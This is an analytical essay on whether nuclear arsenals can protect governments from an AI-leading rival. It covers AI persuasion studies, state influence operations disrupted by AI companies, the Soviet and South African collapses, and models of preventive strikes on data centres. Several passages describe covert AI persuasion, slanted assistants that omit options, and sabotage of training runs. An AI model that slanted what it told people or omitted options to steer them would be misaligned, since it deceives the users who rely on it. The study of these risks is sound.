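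A rival that wanted to weaken a government might therefore do better to mobilise the government's opponents than to convert its supporters, because a movement can succeed without a majority. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that hardly any government since 1900 had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak, though this is partly because people join movements that already seem to be winning.

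The experiments tested only small, safe actions, such as signing a petition in Britain, whereas a protester in Moscow or Pyongyang risks prison or worse. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did, but four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. One of the petition causes was nuclear disarmament, so a rival could in principle use AI persuasion to build public pressure against the arsenal itself, although governments routinely ignore petitions.

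### Foreign campaigns and their audiences

Participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and none received messages they knew came from a hostile state. Real campaigns have to find their own audience, and most of those that AI companies have exposed reached few people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including some used for scams and hacking. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network that tried to turn Americans against new data centres. Another operation, apparently also Chinese, spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It stayed on one platform, most of its posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI gave it the lowest of six grades on a standard scale of reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*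 (2026) concludes that the popularity of the accounts posting the material probably mattered more than whether AI had written it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also lists influence operations among the abuses the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) links the cases in that report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

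In May 2025 Viginum, the French government agency that looks for foreign interference online, described 77 operations by a Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516. The network spread invented stories and faked videos about Western and Ukrainian politicians.

These disclosures probably miss the best campaigns. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and an operator can run an open-weight model without telling anyone. The exposed campaigns also relied mostly on posts, which are less persuasive than conversation. In the 2025 UK study, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that covert operations have begun to hold conversations with their targets.

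The best evidence on persuasion by a hostile state predates modern AI. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users and checked which had seen posts from Russian government-backed accounts before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it went to strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

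People also discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's mistaken beliefs about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Russian and Chinese leaders have spent years telling their citizens that American sources are hostile. Labeling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive, so people's distrust might depend on whose AI wrote it.

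A popular product avoids much of this difficulty because people use it for help with homework or a recipe and have no reason to be wary. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that is asked about dinner and mentions that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants every week. No experiment has measured the effect of a slight, steady slant in such an assistant over several years, which is the case that matters most for a nuclear-armed state whose people rely on a rival's AI.

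### Censorship and domestic models

The most direct defence is to keep foreign AI assistants out, as China already does. People there cannot use ChatGPT without a tool to bypass the state's internet controls. Since August 2023, the government has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In North Korea, almost nobody can reach the open internet.

Censorship works partly because most people make little effort to evade it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) ran an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving some of them free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and few of the others spent much time on blocked news sites. But students who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement stopped, and they became more critical of the government.

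An AI assistant could supply that encouragement, since people would use it for other reasons and come across political content as they did. A censor's best response is to offer a domestic assistant good enough that most people don't look elsewhere. Even if that assistant weren't the best in the world, the results for small models suggest that it could argue the government's case nearly as well as a foreign model could argue against it.

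This defence does more economic harm as the leader pulls ahead. If a foreign assistant made engineers and doctors far more productive, banning it would slow the economy, and the people the state most needed would have the most to gain from evading the ban. A government could allow the foreign system for work and require the supplier to block political discussion, but it would then depend on the supplier to comply. It could also adapt a foreign open-weight model, as Russia or Pakistan might, though it would have to find and remove any slant built into it.

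Democracies find it harder to block foreign speech, but they can control who owns the platforms that carry it. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, partly because members feared that Beijing could use the app's recommendations to influence Americans. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Congress treated the app as a danger that the country's nuclear arsenal, one of the two largest in the world, did not reduce.

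### AI as a support for the government in power

A government has a large advantage over a foreign persuader at home because it already controls schools, broadcasters and often the telephone networks. It can easily get people to listen, which is the hardest part of the task for an outsider. If 14 minutes with a chatbot can move opinion by 13 points, a government can also use that effect by putting its own chatbot on every phone.

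AI also helps the police suppress protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied purchases of facial-recognition systems by local authorities in China. Authorities bought more of these systems after unrest, and places that had bought more had fewer protests than before under similar conditions. Such surveillance can stop people from acting on their beliefs even if a foreign AI has changed their minds.

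The state also uses AI to silence critics. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person had used it to edit status reports on wider covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI took these reports as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

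The case also shows that any police force that relies on a rival's AI risks exposing its operations. The official's requests revealed details of a Chinese security operation to an American company, which published what it learned.

Foreign media can increase support for the governments of the countries they reach. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those who lived where the signal didn't reach. The viewers were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government, apparently because the programmes were a pleasant escape. A foreign AI that entertained people and made their work easier might have the same effect, whatever its owners intended.

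This evidence suggests that AI will help a government with strong police and its own models more than it helps a foreign power trying to undermine it. China fits that description, but Pakistan fits it much less well because it has frequent political turmoil and no leading AI developer.

### Persuading a few officials

A rival might try to persuade the leadership directly, since a leader who no longer wants to resist will not make a nuclear threat. Nobody has run a persuasion experiment on heads of government, and results from experiments on other people do not transfer easily to them.

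Leaders and officials should in some ways be harder to persuade than the public. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue, but 5.4 points among those who knew more. Leaders also get a lot of advice in meetings and short papers, where an AI could not make the large number of claims that gave it its advantage in text. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington told Science News that people who understand how AI models work seem less easily persuaded by them, so training officials might help.

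Officials already ask foreign chatbots for advice. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used such tools for a second opinion. These uses are harmless enough, but an assistant that summarises options for a minister's staff could influence the decision by leaving one out. According to Waldron, David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 UK study and the voter experiments, says that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

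Covert campaigns can also imitate expertise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Such an institute could reach officials who would not read an anonymous post.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did, and listeners could not tell them apart. This weakens the argument in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* that truth would give a leader's own AI advisers an advantage. Truth would help them only if somebody checked the claims and the leader trusted the result.

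AI can check the accuracy of persuasive claims. In the 2025 UK study, a model with web search rated the accuracy of claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A model could also check 37 claims during a single conversation, which a human aide could not do. Most nuclear-armed governments could run an open-weight model for this purpose on their own computers. Checking would be much weaker against selectively chosen true facts or a forecast that resistance will fail, because neither contains a false statement to find.

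A rival might therefore achieve more by persuading a few officials than the public, but the attempt would also be more likely to fail completely. Exposing one campaign does not undo a small shift in public opinion, but a minister who learns that a foreign AI assistant has been shaping his briefings may turn against the supplier altogether, and so may his successor.

### Why influence is hard to answer with a nuclear threat

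A government would first have to detect that an AI had shifted public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect a shift of 1.9 points only because they randomly assigned people to talk to the AI or to a control group. A government whose whole population uses the same foreign assistant has no control group. Opinion always drifts, and the government could not separate the assistant's effect from that of prices, scandals or a tired leadership.

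Identifying who is responsible is just as difficult. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. Officials suspected Russia. Within weeks, Romanian journalists reported that the tax authority had traced the money for part of the campaign to the National Liberal Party, a domestic rival of Georgescu's, whose advertising had apparently ended up promoting him. A foreign state may still have been involved, but threatening one with force on that evidence would have been reckless.

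If a rival's commercial assistant did the persuading, much of the proof would be in its maker's records. Even if a government proved that the assistant was slanted, it could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the slant. In the voter experiments, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to stick to the facts.

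Nuclear-armed states have so far answered foreign influence with measures much milder than nuclear threats. After the 2016 US election, President Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. France has published its findings on Russian influence campaigns and condemned Moscow. In the bargaining model, each campaign threatens so little that stopping it would not justify even a 1% risk of war. A government also has no need to threaten anyone if it can block a service or arrest the people running a campaign.

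A government might still regard foreign influence as a threat to its survival. Russia's 2021 National Security Strategy warns that the country could lose its cultural sovereignty through "Westernisation", and Document No. 9, a Chinese Communist Party directive of 2013, told officials to resist Western ideas about constitutional democracy and a free press. Such fears have some basis. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false online identities to turn Chinese opinion against its government.

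A belief that AI can overthrow governments could be dangerous even if it is wrong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, include "immaculately designed influence operations" among what powerful AI might make possible. They argue that a government that feared for its country's survival might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from obtaining such AI. They also cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Officials who think this way would not be reassured by a chatbot being privately run.

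The danger would be greatest during an uprising, when a leader would have little time to find out whether a foreign AI had helped cause it, and good reason to prefer that explanation to his own unpopularity. If he blamed a rival, he might put nuclear forces on alert to make it stop, but a rival that was not involved would have no way to comply.

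## How nuclear-armed governments have fallen without being attacked

Two political systems that built nuclear weapons have collapsed in peacetime. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and South Africa's white-minority government gave up power in 1994, about three years after it dismantled its bombs. Neither government threatened a foreign state with nuclear weapons to save itself.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses the Soviet collapse as a precedent for AI. It argues that America's richer economy sustained an arms race that Moscow could barely afford, and that the strain contributed to the collapse. If so, a rival has already helped bring down a nuclear superpower by outgrowing it. But the collapse resembles dominance by a rival only to the extent that outside pressure caused it, and historians disagree about how much it did.

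### The Soviet economy and its rival

The Soviet Union still had millions of loyal troops and tens of thousands of weapons of mass destruction as it fell apart, according to the historian Stephen Kotkin's *Armageddon Averted*. Most outside estimates put its 1991 stockpile at around 30,000 nuclear warheads.

The Soviet economy was much weaker than the American one. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) reports a CIA estimate that Soviet output peaked at 57% of American output in 1970, a figure many economists consider too high. Soviet growth rates halved between 1975 and 1980. In the ten years before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, so the Soviet economy shrank by roughly a tenth relative to it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union spent 15% to 20% of its output on defence, at least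 four times the American share, and its subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising.

The technology gap was wider. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced almost 8.7 million. Western and Japanese companies were also pooling their research. According to a study that Brooks and Wohlforth cite, new alliances between firms in information technology and biotechnology rose from fewer than 7 a year in the early 1970s to about 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Soviet firms took no part, because Moscow had closed its economy in the 1920s and Western governments restricted what their companies could sell to the Soviet Union.

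Spying did not close the Soviet technology gap. Vladimir Putin, then a KGB officer, later recalled that Soviet agents grew frustrated when their country's industry repeatedly failed to use the technology they stole. Copying may also fail to keep other countries close to an AI leader, because a country needs firms that can use what it copies.

Soviet leaders did not believe a secure arsenal allowed them to ignore any of this. Senior officers worried that American microelectronics would make their conventional weapons obsolete, and some wanted a crash programme as large as the one that had produced Soviet thermonuclear weapons and missiles. Gorbachev wanted more than survival for the country, and said in 1984 that only faster growth would let it enter the new millennium "as a great and flourishing power".

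### From reform to dissolution

Gorbachev began by planning higher military budgets for 1986 to 1990 and escalating the war in Afghanistan, apparently expecting faster economic growth to cover the cost. He also restricted alcohol sales, which had provided a large share of tax revenue.

A 1987 law gave the managers of Soviet state enterprises much more freedom. *Lessons of the Fall*, an American Affairs essay on the historian Vladislav Zubok's book *Collapse*, explains that managers could set up banks, borrow from them, and sell state assets to themselves or their partners at low official prices, then resell the assets at market prices and hide the profits abroad. The budget deficit grew from 2.4% of output in 1986 to 14% in 1990.

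In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. The next year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. He also allowed contested elections at home, which gave the leaders of the fifteen Soviet republics their own popular mandates. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Boris Yeltsin used the Russian republic's parliament to build a rival government and was elected Russia's president in June 1991.

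That August the KGB's chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and other hard-liners detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and declared a new government. Most of their men obeyed them. Only five of the 500 agents Kryuchkov sent against Gorbachev refused. But the plotters let foreign reporters keep working and underestimated Yeltsin's government, and the coup collapsed within three days. On 1 December Ukrainians voted for independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the union no longer existed, and on 25 December Gorbachev resigned.

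### How much came from outside

Brooks and Wohlforth give outside pressure the largest role, arguing that relative decline and exclusion from globalised production made the old foreign policy too expensive to continue. Their best evidence comes from officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who later joined the coup, said afterwards that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose the United States and its allies. Igor Belousov, who oversaw the arms industry, told colleagues that they needed an arms treaty as they needed bread and water. These men had good reason to claim that Gorbachev had thrown away a strong position, so their agreement that it was weak is persuasive. In 1980–81, years before Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership had privately ruled out sending troops to Poland because it thought another intervention was beyond its means.

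However, Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain only the Soviet retreat abroad, not the collapse of the union. Much of the economic pressure after 1988 also came from failed reforms. Official Russian figures show output falling by 13% in 1991 alone, more than the country had lost relative to the United States in the decade before Gorbachev.

Other scholars put more weight on ideas. Robert English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* criticises Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material explanations and neglecting the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. In such accounts, economic trouble discredits old policies but leaves leaders free to choose among several new ones. This makes outside pressure less important, but it may give foreign influence a larger role, because some of these accounts trace the new ideas to contacts between Soviet and Western intellectuals.

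If they are right, the Soviet Union is a partial precedent for a leadership that stops wanting to resist. Its leaders saw how people lived in the West and came to want a place in the Western order. In the bargaining model, v fell, so a nuclear threat had less to protect. But no foreign government had designed the change or could have relied on it, and Gorbachev had reached many of his views through his own reading and experience.

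Kotkin gives outside pressure the smallest role. He calls the Soviet Union of the early 1980s "lethargically stable", and according to a review in *Inquiries Journal*, he thinks its elite could have kept the system going for decades. A reviewer for the Independent Institute notes that he rejects explanations based on American military spending. In Kotkin's account, the system was decaying from within, but it fell because Gorbachev sincerely believed in a humane socialism and, in trying to create it, weakened the institutions that held the country together. Officials then found they could benefit from the collapse. Zubok likewise blames the reforms more than the problems they were supposed to fix.

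These accounts mostly explain different events, so they conflict less than they appear to. Outside pressure explains the troop cuts and the retreat from Eastern Europe well, but it explains the contested elections poorly, since a government can reduce its commitments abroad without letting its opponents run for office.

China's leaders made the other choice, opening the economy while keeping the Communist Party's monopoly on power, even though China was much poorer than the Soviet Union and further behind the United States. In June 1989 they sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and the party still governs. The American lead gave Soviet leaders a reason to attempt reform, but the reforms they chose were the main cause of the Soviet collapse. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore goes too far in using the Soviet case to suggest that outgrowing and outlasting a nuclear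 rival may be enough to disempower it.

### What Western governments withheld

Western governments did have some leverage, mainly through refusing to sell or lend. They would not relax their limits on technology sales unless Moscow adopted a milder foreign policy. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the US secretary of state that his country wanted to end its isolation and had therefore accepted "such a lopsided deal" on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Partly in the hope of better access to the world economy, the Soviet Union had agreed to a treaty under which it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

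By 1990 Gorbachev also needed money. American Affairs reports that he hoped for as much as $75 billion, while a senior official at the International Monetary Fund thought $20 billion to $30 billion would be enough. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Saudi Arabia each provided $1 billion or $2 billion. President George H. W. Bush was friendly but noncommittal. His treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, said real reform would make the Soviet Union "a third-rate power, which is what we want". Western leaders turned Gorbachev down at a conference in London in July 1991, a month before the coup.

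As in the Suez crisis, the United States only had to withhold money. The Soviet arsenal may even have made help less likely. According to American Affairs, Bush thought it would be irresponsible to keep the communist government alive while it had so many nuclear weapons and was supporting America's enemies. Gorbachev could not credibly threaten nuclear war to get a loan. A loan probably would not have saved the union anyway, because managers were already moving wealth abroad and the republics wanted independence for reasons that money would not have removed.

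### What the Soviet arsenal protected

Nuclear weapons may have mattered more to the peaceful retreat than this history suggests. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge in a footnote that the weapons, though not the cause of the retreat, made it easier to accept by providing "a margin of safety." Eastern Europe had been a buffer against another invasion like Germany's in 1941, which led to the deaths of some 27 million Soviet citizens. A country that can destroy any invader has less need of a buffer, which may help explain why Gorbachev agreed in 1990 that a united Germany could belong to NATO.

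Just before the Soviet collapse, the historian Paul Kennedy observed that no overextended multinational empire had ever retreated to its ethnic base without first losing a great-power war. Schwarz (2002), in a review titled *Armageddon Averted*, quotes this to show how unlikely the peaceful outcome was. Nuclear weapons plausibly explain the exception, because they made a great-power war too dangerous for either side to start. Campbell Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can explain the collapse without making the nuclear revolution central.

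The arsenal also seems to have protected Russia afterwards. Russian output fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s, and in 1996 the army lost a war against separatists in Chechnya, a region of about a million people. No foreign state invaded. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil at independence, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had given them all up by 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. The contrast fits the idea that arsenals deter invasion but doesn't prove it, because none of Russia's neighbours was looking to conquer Russia in the 1990s.

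What Moscow did lose, it lost to people whom it could not sensibly threaten with nuclear weapons.

| What Moscow lost | Who took it | How much force Moscow used |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Eastern Europe, 1989 | Local protesters and reforming communists | None, despite having more than half a million troops there |
| The other republics, 1990–91 | Independence movements and elected parliaments | Limited: troops killed more than 100 people in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius a year later |
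| The Communist Party's rule, 1991 | Yeltsin's Russian government | Tanks in Moscow for three days, during which three protesters died |

A state can protect its territory by threatening a foreign invader's cities. But the people who want to overthrow its government live in its own cities, often beside the government's supporters and its soldiers' families, so threatening them with nuclear weapons would be absurd.

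Nuclear weapons protect a state's territory only against invasion. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Moscow lost about a quarter of its land and nearly half its population to fourteen new states without a foreign army crossing the border. An arsenal also protects whoever controls it. On the evening he resigned, Gorbachev handed the nuclear launch codes to Yeltsin, who had done most to remove him, and the same missiles then deterred attacks on Yeltsin's Russia.

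### South Africa

South Africa's arsenal was tiny and secret. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had planned seven nuclear devices and completed six (de Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). He dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974 and attributed it to fear of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, a fear that grew after Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and led the committee that dismantled the weapons, says the programme was officially for peaceful explosions until about 1977.

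In April 1978, the government approved a three-phase strategy. In the first phase, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If a foreign force threatened South African territory, the government would privately tell the United States or another power about the weapons, hoping this would bring outside help. If no help came, it might announce the weapons or test one underground. Stumpf says the government never planned to attack with them, because it expected massive retaliation, and that it never went beyond the first phase.

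None of the phases dealt with sanctions or revolt, which were becoming the main dangers to the government. Residents of Black townships began to revolt in late 1984, and the government declared a state of emergency in 1985. That year the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans to South African borrowers and other banks followed, so the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. In 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto.

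Earlier pressure had encouraged the nuclear programme. Stumpf says limits on arms sales strengthened the argument for a deterrent. The United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976, and later blocked fuel for a nuclear power station. South Africa responded by enriching its own uranium for both. The fuel was expensive, and the larger enrichment plant closed in 1995 because it could not compete, but the plant had kept the power station from depending on foreign suppliers. A country that lost access to foreign AI might likewise accept an inferior domestic substitute.

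Researchers disagree about whether sanctions helped end apartheid. A post on Duck of Minerva reports an estimate that they reduced South Africa's growth rate by about 1.5% during the 1980s and early 1990s. It says white South Africans were willing to accept this because they feared the alternative was a Soviet-backed government led by the African National Congress (ANC). Economist Philip Levy's *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) concludes that sanctions probably played a very small part, mostly psychological, and that the collapse of the communist bloc mattered more.

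Nelson Mandela disagreed. WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions* reports that after leaving prison in 1990 he urged other countries to keep their sanctions on South Africa, and criticised Bush for lifting the American ones a year later. In an article at South African History Online, a campaigner who had worked for sanctions since 1966 concedes that they were neither swift nor overwhelmingly effective, but still thinks they were important.

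Both sides could be partly right. If the government put the harm from sanctions at 20 units and the likely harm from majority rule at 50, it would hold out. Once the Soviet threat had gone, it might put the harm from majority rule at only 15, and the same sanctions would then be a good reason to negotiate. Economic pressure that has failed for years can succeed when leaders become less afraid of conceding.

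De Klerk took office in September 1989 and changed both nuclear and domestic policy within months. That November he approved dismantling the nuclear weapons in principle. On 2 February 1990 he legalised the ANC, and nine days later he released Mandela. The written order to end the nuclear programme followed on 26 February. Technicians began taking the devices apart in July 1990 and had nearly finished by the end of June 1991, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July. The first election open to all races was in April 1994, and Mandela became president in May.

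In his speech de Klerk said that the external threat had faded. Angola had a ceasefire, a December 1988 agreement provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave, and the Cold War was over. He said a nuclear deterrent had therefore become "superfluous" and was also an obstacle to better foreign relations. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, repeats the explanation about reduced threats without disputing it.

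Scholars have considered other motives for disarming. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, uses dozens of interviews to weigh security against organisational politics and international pressure. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, considers whether South Africa disarmed to signal that it wanted to join the Western democracies. Some observers suspect that de Klerk did not want an ANC government to inherit the bomb, which would fit the timing, though he did not give this as a reason.

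Whatever the motive, de Klerk chose to disarm while his government still controlled the army and the police. He evidently did not think six bombs could help white South Africans keep power. South Africa's case is weaker evidence than the Soviet one, because its arsenal was secret, so it could not deter anyone who did not know about it, and was far too small to threaten a superpower.

### Restraint, speed and the governments that survived

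Both governments fell before they had used all the force available to them. Schwarz emphasises that Soviet leaders could have tried to hold on at any cost, started a foreign war to win support at home, or turned to nuclear blackmail. They tried none of these, and Kotkin credits their "principled restraint". The two cases show that an arsenal does not save a government whose leaders are unwilling to kill large numbers of people to stay in power. Nobody knows what would have happened if more ruthless leaders had demanded Western loans or an end to sanctions while raising the risk of nuclear war.

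Neither government faced a rival growing nearly as fast as some people expect with AGI. If the Soviet economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly than the American one, it would have taken about 70 years to halve in relative size. If the leader's output doubled every year and the follower's every ten years, as in the example at the beginning, the same relative decline would take about 13 months. Soviet leaders needed roughly a decade to recognise their decline and change course. A government facing an AGI-driven rival might not have time to reassess its position in this way, or to try a reform that could go wrong.

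But fast growth abroad might also be easier for a population to tolerate. Soviet citizens faced empty shops while the West grew richer, whereas a country that traded with an AI leader might see its own living standards rise quickly even as it fell behind. The Soviet Union is also a poor guide to dependence on a foreign supplier, because it suffered from being shut out of the world economy and had few Western services to lose.

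Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and only two have since lost their political system in this way. North Korea and Russia, discussed above, have so far withstood severe sanctions. Two out of ten is not a high rate of collapse over several decades, but it is hard to credit nuclear weapons for the survival of the other eight, since most have been stable democracies or have had powerful security forces.

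Communist governments are a closer comparison. Among them, only the Soviet Union and China had nuclear weapons in 1989, and the Soviet government fell while the Chinese one survived. Most of the others fell, but the governments of Cuba, Vietnam, Laos and North Korea survived without nuclear weapons, although North Korea built some later. An arsenal was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a communist party in power, though there are too few cases to rule out that it helped a little.

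In Pakistan, the government fell but the state survived. In October 1999, 17 months after the country's first nuclear tests, General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government of Nawaz Sharif in a bloodless coup. The warheads could not have protected Sharif because the army that removed him already controlled them.

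## What a nuclear-armed state might do if its arsenal did not reassure it

Nuclear weapons did not save the Soviet government or South Africa's apartheid government, and a nuclear-armed government that fell far behind in AI might doubt that its arsenal would save it. It could try to stop the leading state while the gap was still small, threaten nuclear retaliation for economic and political harm, reduce its dependence on other states, or ask the leading state for promises. Several of these options would mainly protect it against attack, which its arsenal already deters better than anything else.

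### Acting while the gap is small

A declining state has a reason to fight early, because a rival that treats it fairly today can't guarantee that it will still do so after growing much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how it can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is.

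Two states without nuclear weapons, one of them declining relative to the other, might disagree over something worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. Suppose the declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now and would suffer losses worth 15 in the fighting. Attacking now is then worth 45 to it (0.6 × 100 − 15). By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 30%, and fighting will be worth only 12 (0.3 × 90 − 15), so its rival will need to offer only that much to keep the peace. Even if the rival also gives up all of this year's 10, waiting brings the declining state only 22, which is less than 45, so it attacks now. Both states would do better by agreeing to split everything equally and permanently, but the rival would have no reason to keep that agreement once it was strong.

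The danger of war depends on how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 57% by next year, waiting would be worth up to 46, so it would not attack. The same could be true the following year and the year after. A state in slow decline can therefore lose much of its power without war ever looking better than waiting.

War does far more harm when both sides have secure arsenals. If the harm to the declining state were 100 instead of 15, fighting now would be worth −40 to it, and it would do better to give up the whole prize. The state might still be tempted to launch a limited attack on the rival's data centres or chip factories, hoping to stop the rival without starting a nuclear war.

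In the bargaining model used above, v is what the state stands to lose and D is the cost of a nuclear war. If an attack that stays limited has a chance s of preventing the loss, it is worth a risk of nuclear war of up to

sv/(D − (1 − s)v)

The table below shows the limits when v is 50 and D is 100. The last column is for a leader who sees only a 20% chance that the loss will happen anyway, which reduces v to 10.

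| Chance that the attack works | Highest risk worth running if the loss is otherwise certain | Highest risk worth running if the loss is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 11.5% | 10% | 1.3% |

The bottom two rows use roughly the success rates from Sytsma's simulations of strong action against the AI frontrunner during an intelligence explosion, begun early and late respectively. A government that felt sure of losing might accept a frightening risk for a one-in-four chance of preventing the loss, while one that thought the loss unlikely would not accept even a 3% risk.

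Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), also treat leaders' beliefs about AI as central in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to another version of the paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack would be most likely if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change would be rapid, and that whoever got there first would keep the lead.

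A leader would also have to think that force could stop the rival without unacceptable losses, and that a stronger rival would eventually fight or make excessive demands. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this, particularly about a rival with a secure arsenal, which is one reason the risk could be low. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders may also think they have time to catch up. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another paper on preventive action, suggests that uncertainty might add to the pressure to strike but also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

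Fear of excessive demands from a rival gives a government a motive for war even if it expects no invasion. A government that fears salami tactics could attack before its rival has made even one small gain.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The target would then be the state catching up, and its arsenal would be useful because nuclear weapons are best at deterring attacks on a state's territory. American analysts have also discussed the second kind of attack. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a researcher at the Washington think tank, raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026),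 reports wide criticism of the idea as reckless. Iran has already treated data centres as military targets, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments use the fear of the sabotage described earlier to keep the peace. A state would not attempt to gain AI dominance if it expected its rivals to disable the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

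The threat itself is not nuclear, but an arsenal could support it by making the victim of sabotage more cautious about retaliating.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the plan would make war more likely. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* builds on an earlier critique, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there would be no obvious threshold for striking. A state might also reach superintelligence before it was attacked and then be able to prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger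 balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering devastating retaliation, whereas this plan requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first.

His point about hundreds of targets is less convincing against covert sabotage, because an intruder who corrupts a training run does not need to destroy every data centre in the country. But the missing threshold is a serious problem, and it is worse when the danger is economic. A spy might find an unusually large training run, but growing sales to foreign hospitals and banks involve no single project to find. A government that had already bought those services might also shut down its own hospitals by sabotaging the leader's data centres.

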